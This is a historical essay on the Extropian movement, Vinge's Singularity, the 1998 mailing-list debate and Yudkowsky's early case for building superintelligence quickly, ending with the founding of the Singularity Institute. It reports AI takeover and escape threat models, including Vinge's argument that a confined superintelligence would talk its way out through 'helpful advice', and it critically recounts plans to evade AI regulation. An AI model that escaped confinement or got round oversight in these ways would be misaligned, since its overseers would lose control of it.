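# From Extropians to the Singularity Institute: how one movement produced both AI safety and its accelerationist opponents

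## Who were the Extropians, and what did they believe?

The Extropians were a group of technological optimists who gathered from 1988 around the philosopher Max More, a magazine called *Extropy* and, in the 1990s, an email list. They were transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits. They wanted to live indefinitely, raise their own intelligence and move into space. Their transhumanism was strongly libertarian, and they mostly wanted governments to stay out of the way.

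The Extropian circle was small, but several of the first people to work full time on the dangers of artificial intelligence came out of it, as did some of their sharpest critics. It is less clear whether today's accelerationists, who want advanced AI as fast as possible, also descend from it. The members argued for years about one inherited idea in particular, that machines might become smarter than people and then change everything.

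### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine, now usually called a superintelligence, as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote him.

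Good was optimistic at first. He claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, a line included in Roanoke College's page of quotations from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. He later thought "survival" should read "extinction". The worry that machines could threaten humanity was not new in 1965. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Samuel Butler in 1863 and quotes Turing in 1951 expecting machines to take control at some stage.

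Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer in San Diego, gave the idea its lasting name, the Singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first printed use of the idea to a January 1983 magazine column. The version usually cited is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He defined the Singularity as the point where existing models of the future fail because technology has created something smarter than people. That something could be a computer, a network that "wakes up" together with its users, a human closely joined to a machine, or a biologically improved human. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

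In the paper's best-known lines, Vinge predicts superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. In the same abstract, he asks whether people can avoid this and, if not, whether they can steer events so as to survive. Most of his answers are gloomy.

He allowed that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and progress might stall before any machine became aware. But he argued that if a Singularity is possible, it will come, even if every government fears it. Each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that bans the work only ensures that someone else makes the advance first.

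Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), had proposed controlling a superhumanly intelligent machine by confining it physically or building rules into it. Vinge thought neither would work. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner with some years of their own time to think would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also get them out. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the latter.

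Vinge wrote that the result could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening, since superhuman minds might treat people the way people treat animals. He still hoped that people could influence the outcome, because they would set the initial conditions and small differences at the start could have large effects, but he admitted that nobody might know which choices would help. He had also hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building AI from scratch, but he couldn't. Humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person.

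Both of the later camps could quote this paper in good faith, because it argues that a ban only lets someone else get the technology first, and also that the technology may kill everyone.

### The magazine, the institute and the list

Max More grew up in England as Max O'Connor and moved from Oxford to Los Angeles in 1987 to take a doctorate in philosophy. He and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow and later became a law professor, published the first issue of *Extropy* in autumn 1988. They printed fifty copies, according to *The Subculture*, a historical chapter about the movement. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and growth. A later statement of the philosophy, reposted as The Rational Argumentator's *Principles of Extropy*, cautions that the word is only a metaphor and does not name a real force. The magazine's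 first subtitle was "Vaccine for Future Shock", later replaced by "Journal of Transhumanist Thought". Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page on the magazine, lists 17 issues up to 1996.

Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) illustrates the Extropians' interests. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote about "pigs in cyberspace", Hal Finney about protecting privacy with electronic cash, J. Storrs Hall about molecular-scale computers, and Max More about transforming oneself.

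The Extropy Institute, a nonprofit, followed in 1990. In *Ben Goertzel Interviews Max More*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2010) credits More with five "Extro" conferences, the first explicitly transhumanist ones. Journalists enjoyed the movement's social side. The Observer (1995) found T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), a special handshake and a habit of taking hopeful new surnames. More was one such name, and another member went by Mark Plus. In September 1998, Morrow posted to the list the abstract of an article he had published years before, which urged members to start work on "Extropia", a community where they could live by their philosophy.

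Most of the arguing happened on the email list. The table lists some of the people who appeared there or in the institute's publications. The middle column matters because writing for the magazine is weaker evidence of belonging than posting to the list, and posting did not imply agreement.

| Name | Trace in the 1990s | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | List posts, 1998 | Co-founding the Singularity Institute; arguing that AI could kill everyone |
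| Robin Hanson | List posts, 1998 | Economics of prediction markets; doubts about a sudden AI takeoff |
| Hal Finney | List posts, 1998; magazine article, 1993 | Receiving the first bitcoin payment |
| Nick Bostrom | Part in the 1998 debate; thanks from More for comments on the Principles | The book *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| Anders Sandberg | List discussion of the Singularity | Research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
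| Damien Broderick | List post, 1998 | Science fiction, and an early book on the Singularity |
| Peter Voss | Thanks from More for comments on the Principles | Founding AI companies; promoting the term "artificial general intelligence" |
| Nick Szabo | Four magazine articles | "Smart contracts" and a forerunner of bitcoin |
| Ralph Merkle | Two magazine articles | Co-inventing public-key cryptography |

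The list is striking for so small a group, but it leaves out the many people who posted and never became known for anything. Bostrom's reputation also changed a good deal. By 2015, when The New Yorker profiled him in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he was known for his warnings about AI, and many prominent researchers thought his basic views implausible or a distraction from more immediate questions.

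### The Extropian Principles

More wrote and kept revising *The Extropian Principles*, which set out what members had in common. When the list moved to a new server in July 1996, he posted version 2.6 for newcomers (More, 1996). The initials of its five principles spell BEST DO IT SO.

*Boundless expansion* meant more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, and endless growth into the universe. Max More saw no fixed limit on resources, since markets encourage conservation and substitution and space holds plenty more. He was scathing about "apocalyptic environmentalism", which he thought relied on imaginary catastrophes and irresponsible predictions of doom. The people who later came to fear AI therefore had to bring their own prediction of doom to an audience that had learned to distrust them.

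*Self-transformation* ranged from critical thinking and meditation to brain implants. Members would take risks with their own bodies and resist any state that tried to decide for them what was safe.

More used *dynamic optimism* to mean optimism that spurs people to act, and he contrasted it with faith, in which people wait passively for a rescuer. He included the Singularity under this heading but hedged, writing that accelerating progress leads there "in the eyes of some of us".

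*Intelligent technology* meant using science to overcome natural limits. In one sentence More favoured "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies, and two sentences later he favoured "surging ahead". He doesn't seem to have seen any conflict between them. Artificial intelligence comes ninth in his list of the technologies that would bring the change, after others such as genetic engineering, virtual reality and large databases. He expected people to merge with their machines and become posthuman. He hardly mentions the possibility of a separate machine mind whose goals might differ from theirs.

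*Spontaneous order* was the political principle. More argued that complex systems such as markets and ecosystems organise themselves, and that prices carry more information than any committee could collect. He looked forward to a world that had evolved past democracy as well as feudalism and authoritarianism, with power spread among autonomous agents. His recommended reading included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which makes the case for a society without a state.

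The wording of the Extropian Principles softened from one version to the next. In version 2.01 (August 1992, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation), members seek "personal power", which had become "effectiveness" by 1996. More (1998) revised the principles heavily in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*. He replaced boundless expansion with *perpetual progress* and the unlimited lifespan with an indefinite one. He removed the attack on apocalyptic environmentalism and the sentence about the Singularity, but kept the line about maintaining the pace of progress. He also added that members did not pursue technology for its own sake.

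The largest change in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) was political. More replaced spontaneous order with *open society*, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a society that tolerates criticism and corrects itself. He removed the passage about evolving past democracy and added the rule of law. Members could now pursue their goals under many kinds of government, but not authoritarian ones. More also added two principles, *self-direction* and *rational thinking*, bringing the total to seven, though much of their text came from the earlier section on self-transformation.

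More made these changes in public and took suggestions. Dan Fabulich, a list member, complained that he constantly had to explain "dynamic" optimism, and More settled on "practical" optimism. The revisions lost the acronym, which More told Fabulich he regretted. Some members hated the result. *v2.5 vs v3.0*, a post from October 2000, criticizes the new text line by line in capital letters and says that a phrase about emotional refinement makes the movement sound like a brainwashing cult.

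### The 1998 debate on Vinge

More had posted his first draft of version 3.0 on 4 September 1998. Two days later the list began discussing the Singularity, which he was about to drop from the document. Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, had noticed that everyone who expected a Singularity had a different one in mind, so no single conception was ever properly examined. He tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's. He later put fifteen of the posts online, and they show that the group agreed on very little.

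The first disagreement was about speed. Vinge thought progress would accelerate because faster minds run faster simulations. Hanson pointed out that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Finney (1998) replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to matter, and that within a few decades they would be most of it. Hanson answered that if Finney was right, the economy might double every two years, which would be fast but perhaps not what Vinge had in mind.

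Hanson then took on what he called the nearest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, from an essay by Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen. Say that computer speed doubles every two years with humans doing the research, and that computers as capable as humans then take the work over. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The intervals add up to a finite total:

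2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that research doesn't work this way. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of hardware had not shrunk to match. Nobody would expect the doubling time to halve if the number of chip researchers doubled next year.

This seems to me-too-simple arithmetic even to its inventor.

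Yudkowsky agreed that the calculation was too simple. He replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, most importantly, better rather than faster thinking. He actually based his forecast on what he thought he could build himself. Given computing power equal to a human brain's and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

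Damien Sullivan, a regular on the list, did not think an explosion was inevitable. He said engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that loop had produced steady exponential growth. Max More, also a sceptic, expected a surge but no Singularity, because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments that take time, and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

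They disagreed just as much about how strange the future would be. Vinge compared the gap between posthumans and humans to the gap between a human and a chimpanzee, or a goldfish. Finney argued that this analogy proved less than people thought. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, yet it correctly treats humans as large animals to avoid, and he thought people might predict posthumans in the same rough way. Mike Lorrey thought the Singularity was a horizon that recedes as you approach it. Sullivan suggested it had already happened, since companies build things that no single mind can grasp.

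Bostrom's contribution looks the most important now. He argued that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligence if they knew what it valued, and that its makers could choose those values. He saw no reason why a very intelligent mind would develop worthy goals by itself. It might want to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine anyone building such a mind except by a serious mistake. Yudkowsky, at the time, trusted superior intelligence to find the right goals.

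Vinge's replies frustrated Hanson. Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence looks achievable, and the progress that follows will be harder to understand than past progress. Asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. His second choice was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson answered "O.K. Uncle" and complained that the concept amounted to big changes once superhumans arrive. At the end of the two weeks, Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin.

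That same year Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted a transhumanism that universities could take seriously and that people of any politics could join. The association's journal soon published a paper by Hanson on whether a Singularity was imminent. The Extropy Institute's board closed the institute in 2006, on the grounds that its mission was essentially complete. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, an essay by a former director of both organisations, the association changed its name to Humanity+ in 2008.

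## Why did the first singularitarians want superintelligence as fast as possible?

In 1998, most of the people arguing about Vinge's Singularity on the Extropian list wanted to know whether it would happen, but Eliezer Yudkowsky was already trying to bring it about. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he had come across the idea in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

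In November 1996, at seventeen, Yudkowsky published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He recommended it to all humans on Earth in *Sites*, his announcement to the list (Yudkowsky, 1996). He promised to make clear how incomprehensible beings smarter than people would be, and he offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The 1996 text of *Staring into the Singularity* is hard to find. A commenter under *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a post on the website LessWrong, could find no copy older than 2000. A later version (Yudkowsky, 2001) opens by asking what happens when AIs do the research that doubles computing speed, which is the calculation Hanson attacked in 1998. Yudkowsky's posts to the mailing list are safer evidence of what he believed in 1996.

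In one of them, from 3 December 1996, Yudkowsky quoted the essay's definition of smartness: what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. He then imagined a mind one step up, for which everything people can invent is obvious. It would take in all human knowledge at once, the way a person takes in a picture. He admitted he had thought of this step in about thirty seconds, but was sure something at least as drastic was coming.

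### From believers to activists

In April 1999 Yudkowsky started an email list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. (Its charter gives the launch date as 11 March, apparently a slip for the 11 April in the announcement.) Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, wrote that Extropians complained that their own list had too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many bad posts. He would therefore approve each member of the new list. He wanted people with time, brains, influence or money, and he would relax the standards for any vaguely interested millionaire because he thought the movement had plenty of brains but not much money.

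He also barred members from debating philosophy, ethics, or whether a given future was desirable in principle. They could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but anyone who wanted a longer argument had to go back to the Extropian list. This was a sensible way to keep the list practical, but it left the people most eager to build superintelligence little room there to discuss whether to build it.

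Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity, according to *Lexicon of Terms*, a reposted transhumanist glossary. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave the word a more demanding meaning. Yudkowsky wanted it to mean an advocate of the event rather than a believer in the idea, and defined a Singularitarian as someone "who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He proposed a rough scale on which helping when the chance arises counts for 25%, looking for chances for 50%, and making plans and creating chances for 80%. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already set out his own plan, which included founding an institution to do the work.

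The new meaning caught on for a while. When More (2001) updated his glossary of Extropian words, he listed "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he still had to add. Later writers, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, used the word more loosely. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Yudkowsky suggested, possibly as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

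Four of the nine principles define a Singularitarian, and the other five describe what Singularitarians tend to think. Globalism, one of the defining four, excludes anyone who wants a private Singularity. A Singularitarian who believed that the first group to build AI would control the universe had to be willing to let another Singularitarian build it. Singularitarians could even believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, as long as they expected it to kill them too.

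Yudkowsky published the *Principles* on 1 January 2000, but the surviving text is a revision from 19 April 2001. By then he had begun work on Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals stay good for people as it improves itself, and he had added remarks about it in at least three places. In one he looks back on a time when he was *sure* that superintelligent meant super-ethical. Because a cautious sentence in the *Principles* may date from 2001, the 1990s posts are a better guide to how confident he was before then.

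### A greater mind would know better

The oldest of his arguments for speed is philosophical. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. People do not know what is ultimately worth doing.
2. A much smarter mind would question all its goals and, if some goal is right in itself, would find it.
3. Having found the right goal, it would pursue it, whatever goals its programmers had given it.
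4. **So** people should build such a mind as soon as they can.

Yudkowsky reached this view by thinking about how goals depend on one another. Crossing a room is worth doing if it gets you a tissue, and a tissue is worth having if it stops your nose itching. The chain eventually ends in a goal that came from evolution or upbringing without any justification. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself without a further goal, much as a First Cause needs no earlier cause. He hadn't found one, but he could work towards a mind that might, which is why the meaning was "interim". He expected that a superintelligence would reason the same way if it hadn't found one either.

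He therefore concluded that programmers should not build in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He thought such rules could interfere with the machine's own moral reasoning and backfire badly.

A correspondent objected that "self-justifying" is an empty term because justification relates two different things. Yudkowsky answered that reference also relates one sentence to another, yet some sentences refer to themselves. His reply shows that the term could mean something, but not that any goal is self-justifying. His only example of a self-justifying thing was whatever explains why anything exists at all.

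Premise 3 is much weaker, because a mind might work out what is right and not care. Yudkowsky partly saw this in 1996, when he wrote that the machine's ethics depended on whether the Meaning could override its built-in goals, but he assumed that it probably could. Bostrom pressed this objection in the 1998 debate, and Yudkowsky later gave up the premise.

Even if every premise of the argument is true, it does not follow that anyone survives. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky was sure that the "Powers", Vinge's word for superintelligences, would be ethical and would therefore spare people. By September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he was still sure they would be ethical but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He did not slow down, and wrote that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities of the dark outcomes were anywhere between 0% and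 90%.

How could such a large risk make so little difference? Part of the answer is a kind of wager, which he set out in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He thought there was a moderate chance that life is meaningless, in which case a superintelligence would realise that all goals have zero value and simply stop. But if nothing has value, then nothing people do now matters either, so they can ignore the possibility when they decide what to do. Suppose *m* is the probability that something really matters. The expected value of any action is then

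*m* × (its value if something matters) + (1 − *m*) × 0

and the last term is zero whatever you choose. Only the worlds with real meaning count, and in those worlds he expected the superintelligence to find the meaning and act on it.

The wager covers only two cases, that there are values any sufficiently clever mind would discover or that there are no values at all. Most people's values fit neither case. Parents care about their children whether or not an alien intelligence would agree, and if that sort of value counts, people have a great deal to lose from a machine that doesn't share it. Yudkowsky came closer to this view in the surviving text of the *Principles*, where he says that if no objective morality exists, the meaning he would choose is "Apotheosis", his word for a future of endless growth for every human being.

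In the same document, Yudkowsky imagined that we somehow knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including himself and all other Singularitarians. He wrote that this "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, might still be a goal that all humanity could share. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar".

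He wasn't recommending extinction, which he ranked well below Apotheosis. He partly meant the passage as an exercise, since a possibility you have faced openly loses some of its power to scare you, but he also meant the comparison seriously. His 1998 post had already asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater". The comparison only works if the machine that survives the Shiva-Singularity really is better than the people who die in it. He thought it would be, because a greater mind would know what is right.

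### Beating nanotechnology

His other main reason for hurrying was fear. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably bring a very short war across the whole planet, and he called its arrival a "deadline" that AI research had to beat. The argument goes:

1. Sooner or later, someone will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
2. A nanotechnological superweapon would probably end in a war that destroys humanity.
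3. A superintelligence can have a conscience, and a weapon can't.
4. **So** humanity's best chance is to get the superintelligence first, which means speeding up AI.

Yudkowsky called this "the survivalist reason to be a Singularitarian". In present-day terms, this is an argument from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. He wanted speed because he thought the future was extremely dangerous and the slow route was deadlier.

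The logic is easy to write down. Let *q* be the chance that superintelligence comes first, *a* the chance that humanity survives if it does, and *n* the chance that humanity survives if the superweapon comes first. Then

chance of survival = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *n*

If *a* is larger than *n*, raising *q* improves the odds. With invented values of 50% for *a* and 5% for *n*, extra effort that raises *q* from 40% to 60% increases the overall chance of survival from 23% to 32%. But if the rush also makes the AI more dangerous, so that *a* falls to 30%, the chance drops to 20%, which is lower than it would have been without hurrying.

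Yudkowsky's early writing includes no such penalty for haste. If intelligence brings ethics with it, a machine built in a rush is as moral as one built carefully, and haste does not change *a*. The case for building superintelligence before nanotechnology therefore implicitly depended on the claim that a greater mind would have better moral judgment. Once he dropped that claim, he could keep the whole survivalist argument and still conclude that careless AI research was a threat.

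Winning the race also depended on an AI being able to improve far beyond human level. Max More had doubted that an AI with human-level ability would do so, and Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered with a rough model of a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and rewrites itself. In the model, the program's intelligence depends on its computing power, which is roughly fixed in the short run, and on how efficiently it uses that power. A smarter program can make its own code more efficient, which makes it smarter again. This process runs away if each round brings at least as large a gain as the last, but the program gets stuck if the gains shrink.

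He granted More that human level was a reasonable guess for where the AI would get stuck, because nearly all humans think at about the same level and that might mark some universal barrier. But he pointed out that brains don't redesign themselves, so their limits are weak evidence about a program that does. He expected the AI to stall below human level until it understood its own architecture, and then to surpass people quickly. If it did stall at human level, he thought it could stay there for ten years at most. He repeated several times that More might be right. His model included no measurements, and he subtitled the essay "A Series of Educated Guesses".

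In the same essay, he expected the AI to be able to create nanotechnology for itself after its jump. Winning the race would therefore still bring the dangerous technology into the world, but the superintelligence would control it, and the outcome would depend on what the superintelligence wanted.

He also argued from the absence of any sign of aliens. If a species could go on forever with human-level minds, some older species would have spread through the universe and reached Earth by now. He concluded that something must happen to all of them, so humanity couldn't stay as it was. But he admitted that this evidence gave his case little support, because a species that safely built superintelligence should be visible too, and he couldn't think of any outcome consistent with what we see.

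The deadline has not held up as a forecast. AI has advanced rapidly, and nobody has fought the war he expected. The argument was still reasonable for someone who believed its premises. He knew that other people held the opposite premises, since he mentions having seen arguments that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that AI would inevitably exterminate humanity.

### The daily death toll

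The simplest argument was moral, and by Yudkowsky's account it was what got him into this in the first place:

1. About 150,000 people die every day.
2. A benevolent superintelligence could put an end to death, along with poverty, cruelty and most other suffering.
3. Each day of delay therefore costs about 150,000 lives.
4. **So** it should come as soon as possible.

That is nearly 55 million people a year. Yudkowsky also wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive, and that he wanted them to stay alive until Apotheosis. He said he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye, because he was working to end all such suffering permanently. He does not seem indifferent to human beings in these pages, despite what he said about spare atoms.

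Premise 2 applies only to a "benevolent" superintelligence. If the machine is benevolent, building it sooner saves 150,000 people for each day gained, but if it kills everyone, building it sooner takes away the time they had left. The death toll is a reason to want a good superintelligence early, but it isn't evidence that the one being built will be good. Both sides still argue about whether even a small extra risk outweighs years of such deaths. In 2000 Yudkowsky had little need to ask this, because he thought delay also increased the risk.

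The argument also fits poorly with his philosophy. He said that he didn't know what was ultimately worthwhile and would defer to a greater mind, which is inconsistent with being certain that each of those deaths was a tragedy that justified hurrying. Yet in practice he was certain, and he seems to have doubted only whether he could prove that saving people was good.

### Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky asked whether Singularitarians should try to ban or delay nanotechnology, since they feared it would start a world-ending war and a delay would give AI more time. He rejected the idea. His rule of Nonsuppression was that Singularitarians should not try to hold back any technology, including the ones they feared.

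Some of this was inheritance. He traced Singularitarians back through transhumanist anarcho-capitalism, the belief in a society run entirely by markets, to libertarian science fiction, and he noted that everyone in that line of descent despised Luddites. But he said that an intellectual heritage isn't an argument, and he gave several. The best known is about who would obey a ban:

1. People will keep trying to develop a powerful technology unless someone stops them by force.
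2. Western democracies can stop their own researchers, but rogue states and terrorists will carry on in secret.
3. **So** a ban does not prevent the technology and puts it in worse hands.

Vinge had said much the same about governments and AI in 1993. Yudkowsky added a comparison with the atomic bomb, arguing that if the Allies had refused to develop it, they could have handed victory to Hitler or later to Stalin. Yet he fully supported stopping nuclear weapons from *spreading*, which also takes coercion, so he accepted that states can sometimes hold back a dangerous technology.

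Whether terrorists or rival governments can do this depends on how hard the technology is to build and hide. A program that a few people could write on ordinary computers would be almost impossible to police. But Yudkowsky's forecast in the 1998 debate had assumed an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and terrorists don't run projects of that size. A large state might, so this objection weakens the worry about terrorists much more than the worry about rival governments.

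He also thought that fear of technology spreads, which he compared to dropping a match in a fireworks factory:

1. Anyone who looks into nanotechnology will soon come across AI, brain implants and the rest.
2. A legislature that regulates one of them will therefore go on to regulate them all.
3. Humanity needs AI in order to survive.
4. **So** nobody should ask for regulation, even of a technology that really is dangerous.

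He warned that pushing for a Nanotechnology Safety Act would lead to a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". This is the weakest of his arguments. He gave no example of regulation spreading this way, and his own nuclear case counts against it, since governments have restricted nuclear weapons for decades without restricting every other powerful technology. The third premise also assumes most of what is in dispute. If AI is itself likely to kill everyone, it would be good for a nanotechnology law to expand to cover AI.

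One defence of Nonsuppression treats it as a truce. For every transhumanist who loves technology A and believes that B will destroy the world, there is probably another who believes the reverse. Either one might gain by getting the other's work banned, but if both try, they sabotage each other and less thoughtful people end up in charge. Yudkowsky compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Under the truce, you could still directly oppose a project that deliberately moved against you or your technology.

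In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do fairly well if they cooperate, but here, if you are right about B, cooperation ends with everybody dead. The truce only makes sense if you expect A to arrive first, if you think suppression would fail anyway, or if you doubt your own judgement. Yudkowsky believed all three to some degree. He wrote that he could not presume to know better than the people developing "dangerous" technologies, and that for all he knew, AI hardware would need nanotechnology research. He thought that steering the future by suppression was like trying "to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

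Finally, he argued that even if delay were possible, it would leave humanity with the same basic options, while many people then alive died of old age. But if researchers could use the time to learn how to build a safer AI, the options would be different.

Singularitarians still rejected delay after they had begun to worry that AI could be dangerous. *Singularitarian FAQ*, an introduction edited by Gordon Worley and written after Friendly AI had become part of the programme, says that an AI built at the time would very probably be unfriendly, stupid or evil. Worley still wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". He reported that most Singularitarians thought that if it hadn't come by 2030, some existential disaster had probably prevented it. He saw no conflict between speed and safety because he thought the research bringing the Singularity closer was also making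 it safer. That could be true only if people learn to control these machines at least as quickly as they learn to build them, and he gave no reason to expect this.

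## What was the Singularity Institute founded to do?

Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000, the same day as the *Singularitarian Principles*. In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians that the target date was 2010, assuming people started soon.

The plan called for a nonprofit to run the work, and he co-founded the Singularity Institute that July. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it campaigns to stop the kind of machine its founders wanted to build. MIRI now says that the founders wanted to speed up AI, but the institute's early tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly" AI, which makes it sound like a safety organisation from the start.

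### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky called the plan an "interventionist timeline" because he wanted to change the future rather than predict it. He set 2010 as the deadline and preferred 2005. These were his guesses at how soon an AI had to be built to arrive before nanotechnology, not the dates he thought most likely for superintelligence. He allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly.

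The plan would succeed if it produced at least one mind beyond human level "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". It would fail if anything wiped out intelligent life in the Solar System first, and he counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure.

He wanted other people to do most of the work because he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. A small team would write only a core architecture, called Aicore, and release it as open source, so anyone could read, use and improve the code. Volunteers would test and extend it, as they had with the Linux operating system. Companies would then build an industry on top of it, much as they had built the Web on a few shared protocols.

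AI companies had often attracted investors by promising to replace human experts, and then failed. Yudkowsky wanted to sell cheaper software, which was a duller promise. People have a visual cortex but no equivalent for code, so he compared a programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" could find bugs, and later versions could do some of the program's reasoning. By his figures, information technology made up half of capital spending in the United States, so there was plenty of money to save. The work would also serve the real goal, since a program that understands source code is a step towards one that can rewrite its own.

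Yudkowsky worked backwards from the last step, a seed AI called Elisson that he had described in a 1998 essay, "Coding a Transhuman AI". In the early hours of 28 April 1999, he saw a path to it that started with a new programming language, Flare, and went through a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that improves itself. Chrystalyn, the first version of Aicore, would be much simpler than Elisson and unable to learn new subjects by itself. He took encouragement from Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had come up with new ideas in game-playing and chip design. At the end of the plan, Singularitarians would rent supercomputers and run what he called the Last Program.

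The money would come mainly from Silicon Valley millionaires. He noted that even charities that ask for small donations typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors. The institute would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. He thought an organisation of that size could probably reach the Singularity, given unlimited time.

He thought the safest path would have no interference from politicians, no television programmes about the Singularity, and opponents of technology who were busy "worrying about something else". He doubted that these conditions would last. He also considered whether it was ethical to leave ordinary people out, and decided that the question was somewhat moot because they would hear about the project eventually. But hearing about it would not give them a say in it, and he meant to resist regulation, the main way they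 could have one.

Yudkowsky thought Singularitarians should oppose any government attempt to regulate AI and, if they lost, evade the rules. The project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Its members should keep copies of their work offshore and be ready to become an anonymous network exchanging encrypted code. This went well beyond Nonsuppression, the principle that Singularitarians should not ask for bans themselves. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States, but he had already dropped the idea of running the Last Program across the Internet, mainly because it would attract public or government opposition.

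No heading in the plan's table of contents is about the AI's goals or how to make it safe. The longest section listed covers what to do if nanotechnology comes first. Yudkowsky's statement of purpose stops at the point where the AI "can decide what to do next". That makes sense for someone who trusted a greater mind to decide well, and it is good evidence of what worried him when he planned the institute.

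### A small institute in Atlanta

In September 1999, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians how their own institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had incorporated and found their first funders (*History of ExI and Foresight?*). He added that they could surely guess why he wanted to know.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had met Brian, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropian list, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article. The article says the institute was founded in Atlanta on 22 July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July, which is probably safer because it matches the incorporation date on the institute's website.

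By 1 September, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now believed that a private team could design a seed AI with far fewer resources, so the new institute meant to build the superintelligence itself, no longer working in the open and perhaps without needing an AI industry. The old strategy became a fallback.

When Natasha Vita-More, later president of the Extropy Institute, asked whether the Singularity Institute's founders were there to study the Singularity or to "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky replied: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that their analysis showed this was significantly more promising than anything else they could do, and that time was valuable. Brian Atkins, signing as director, left conferences and publicity to another enthusiast, John Smart. The day before, Yudkowsky had told the mailing list that they cared about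 the Singularity as a physical event, not about spreading the idea.

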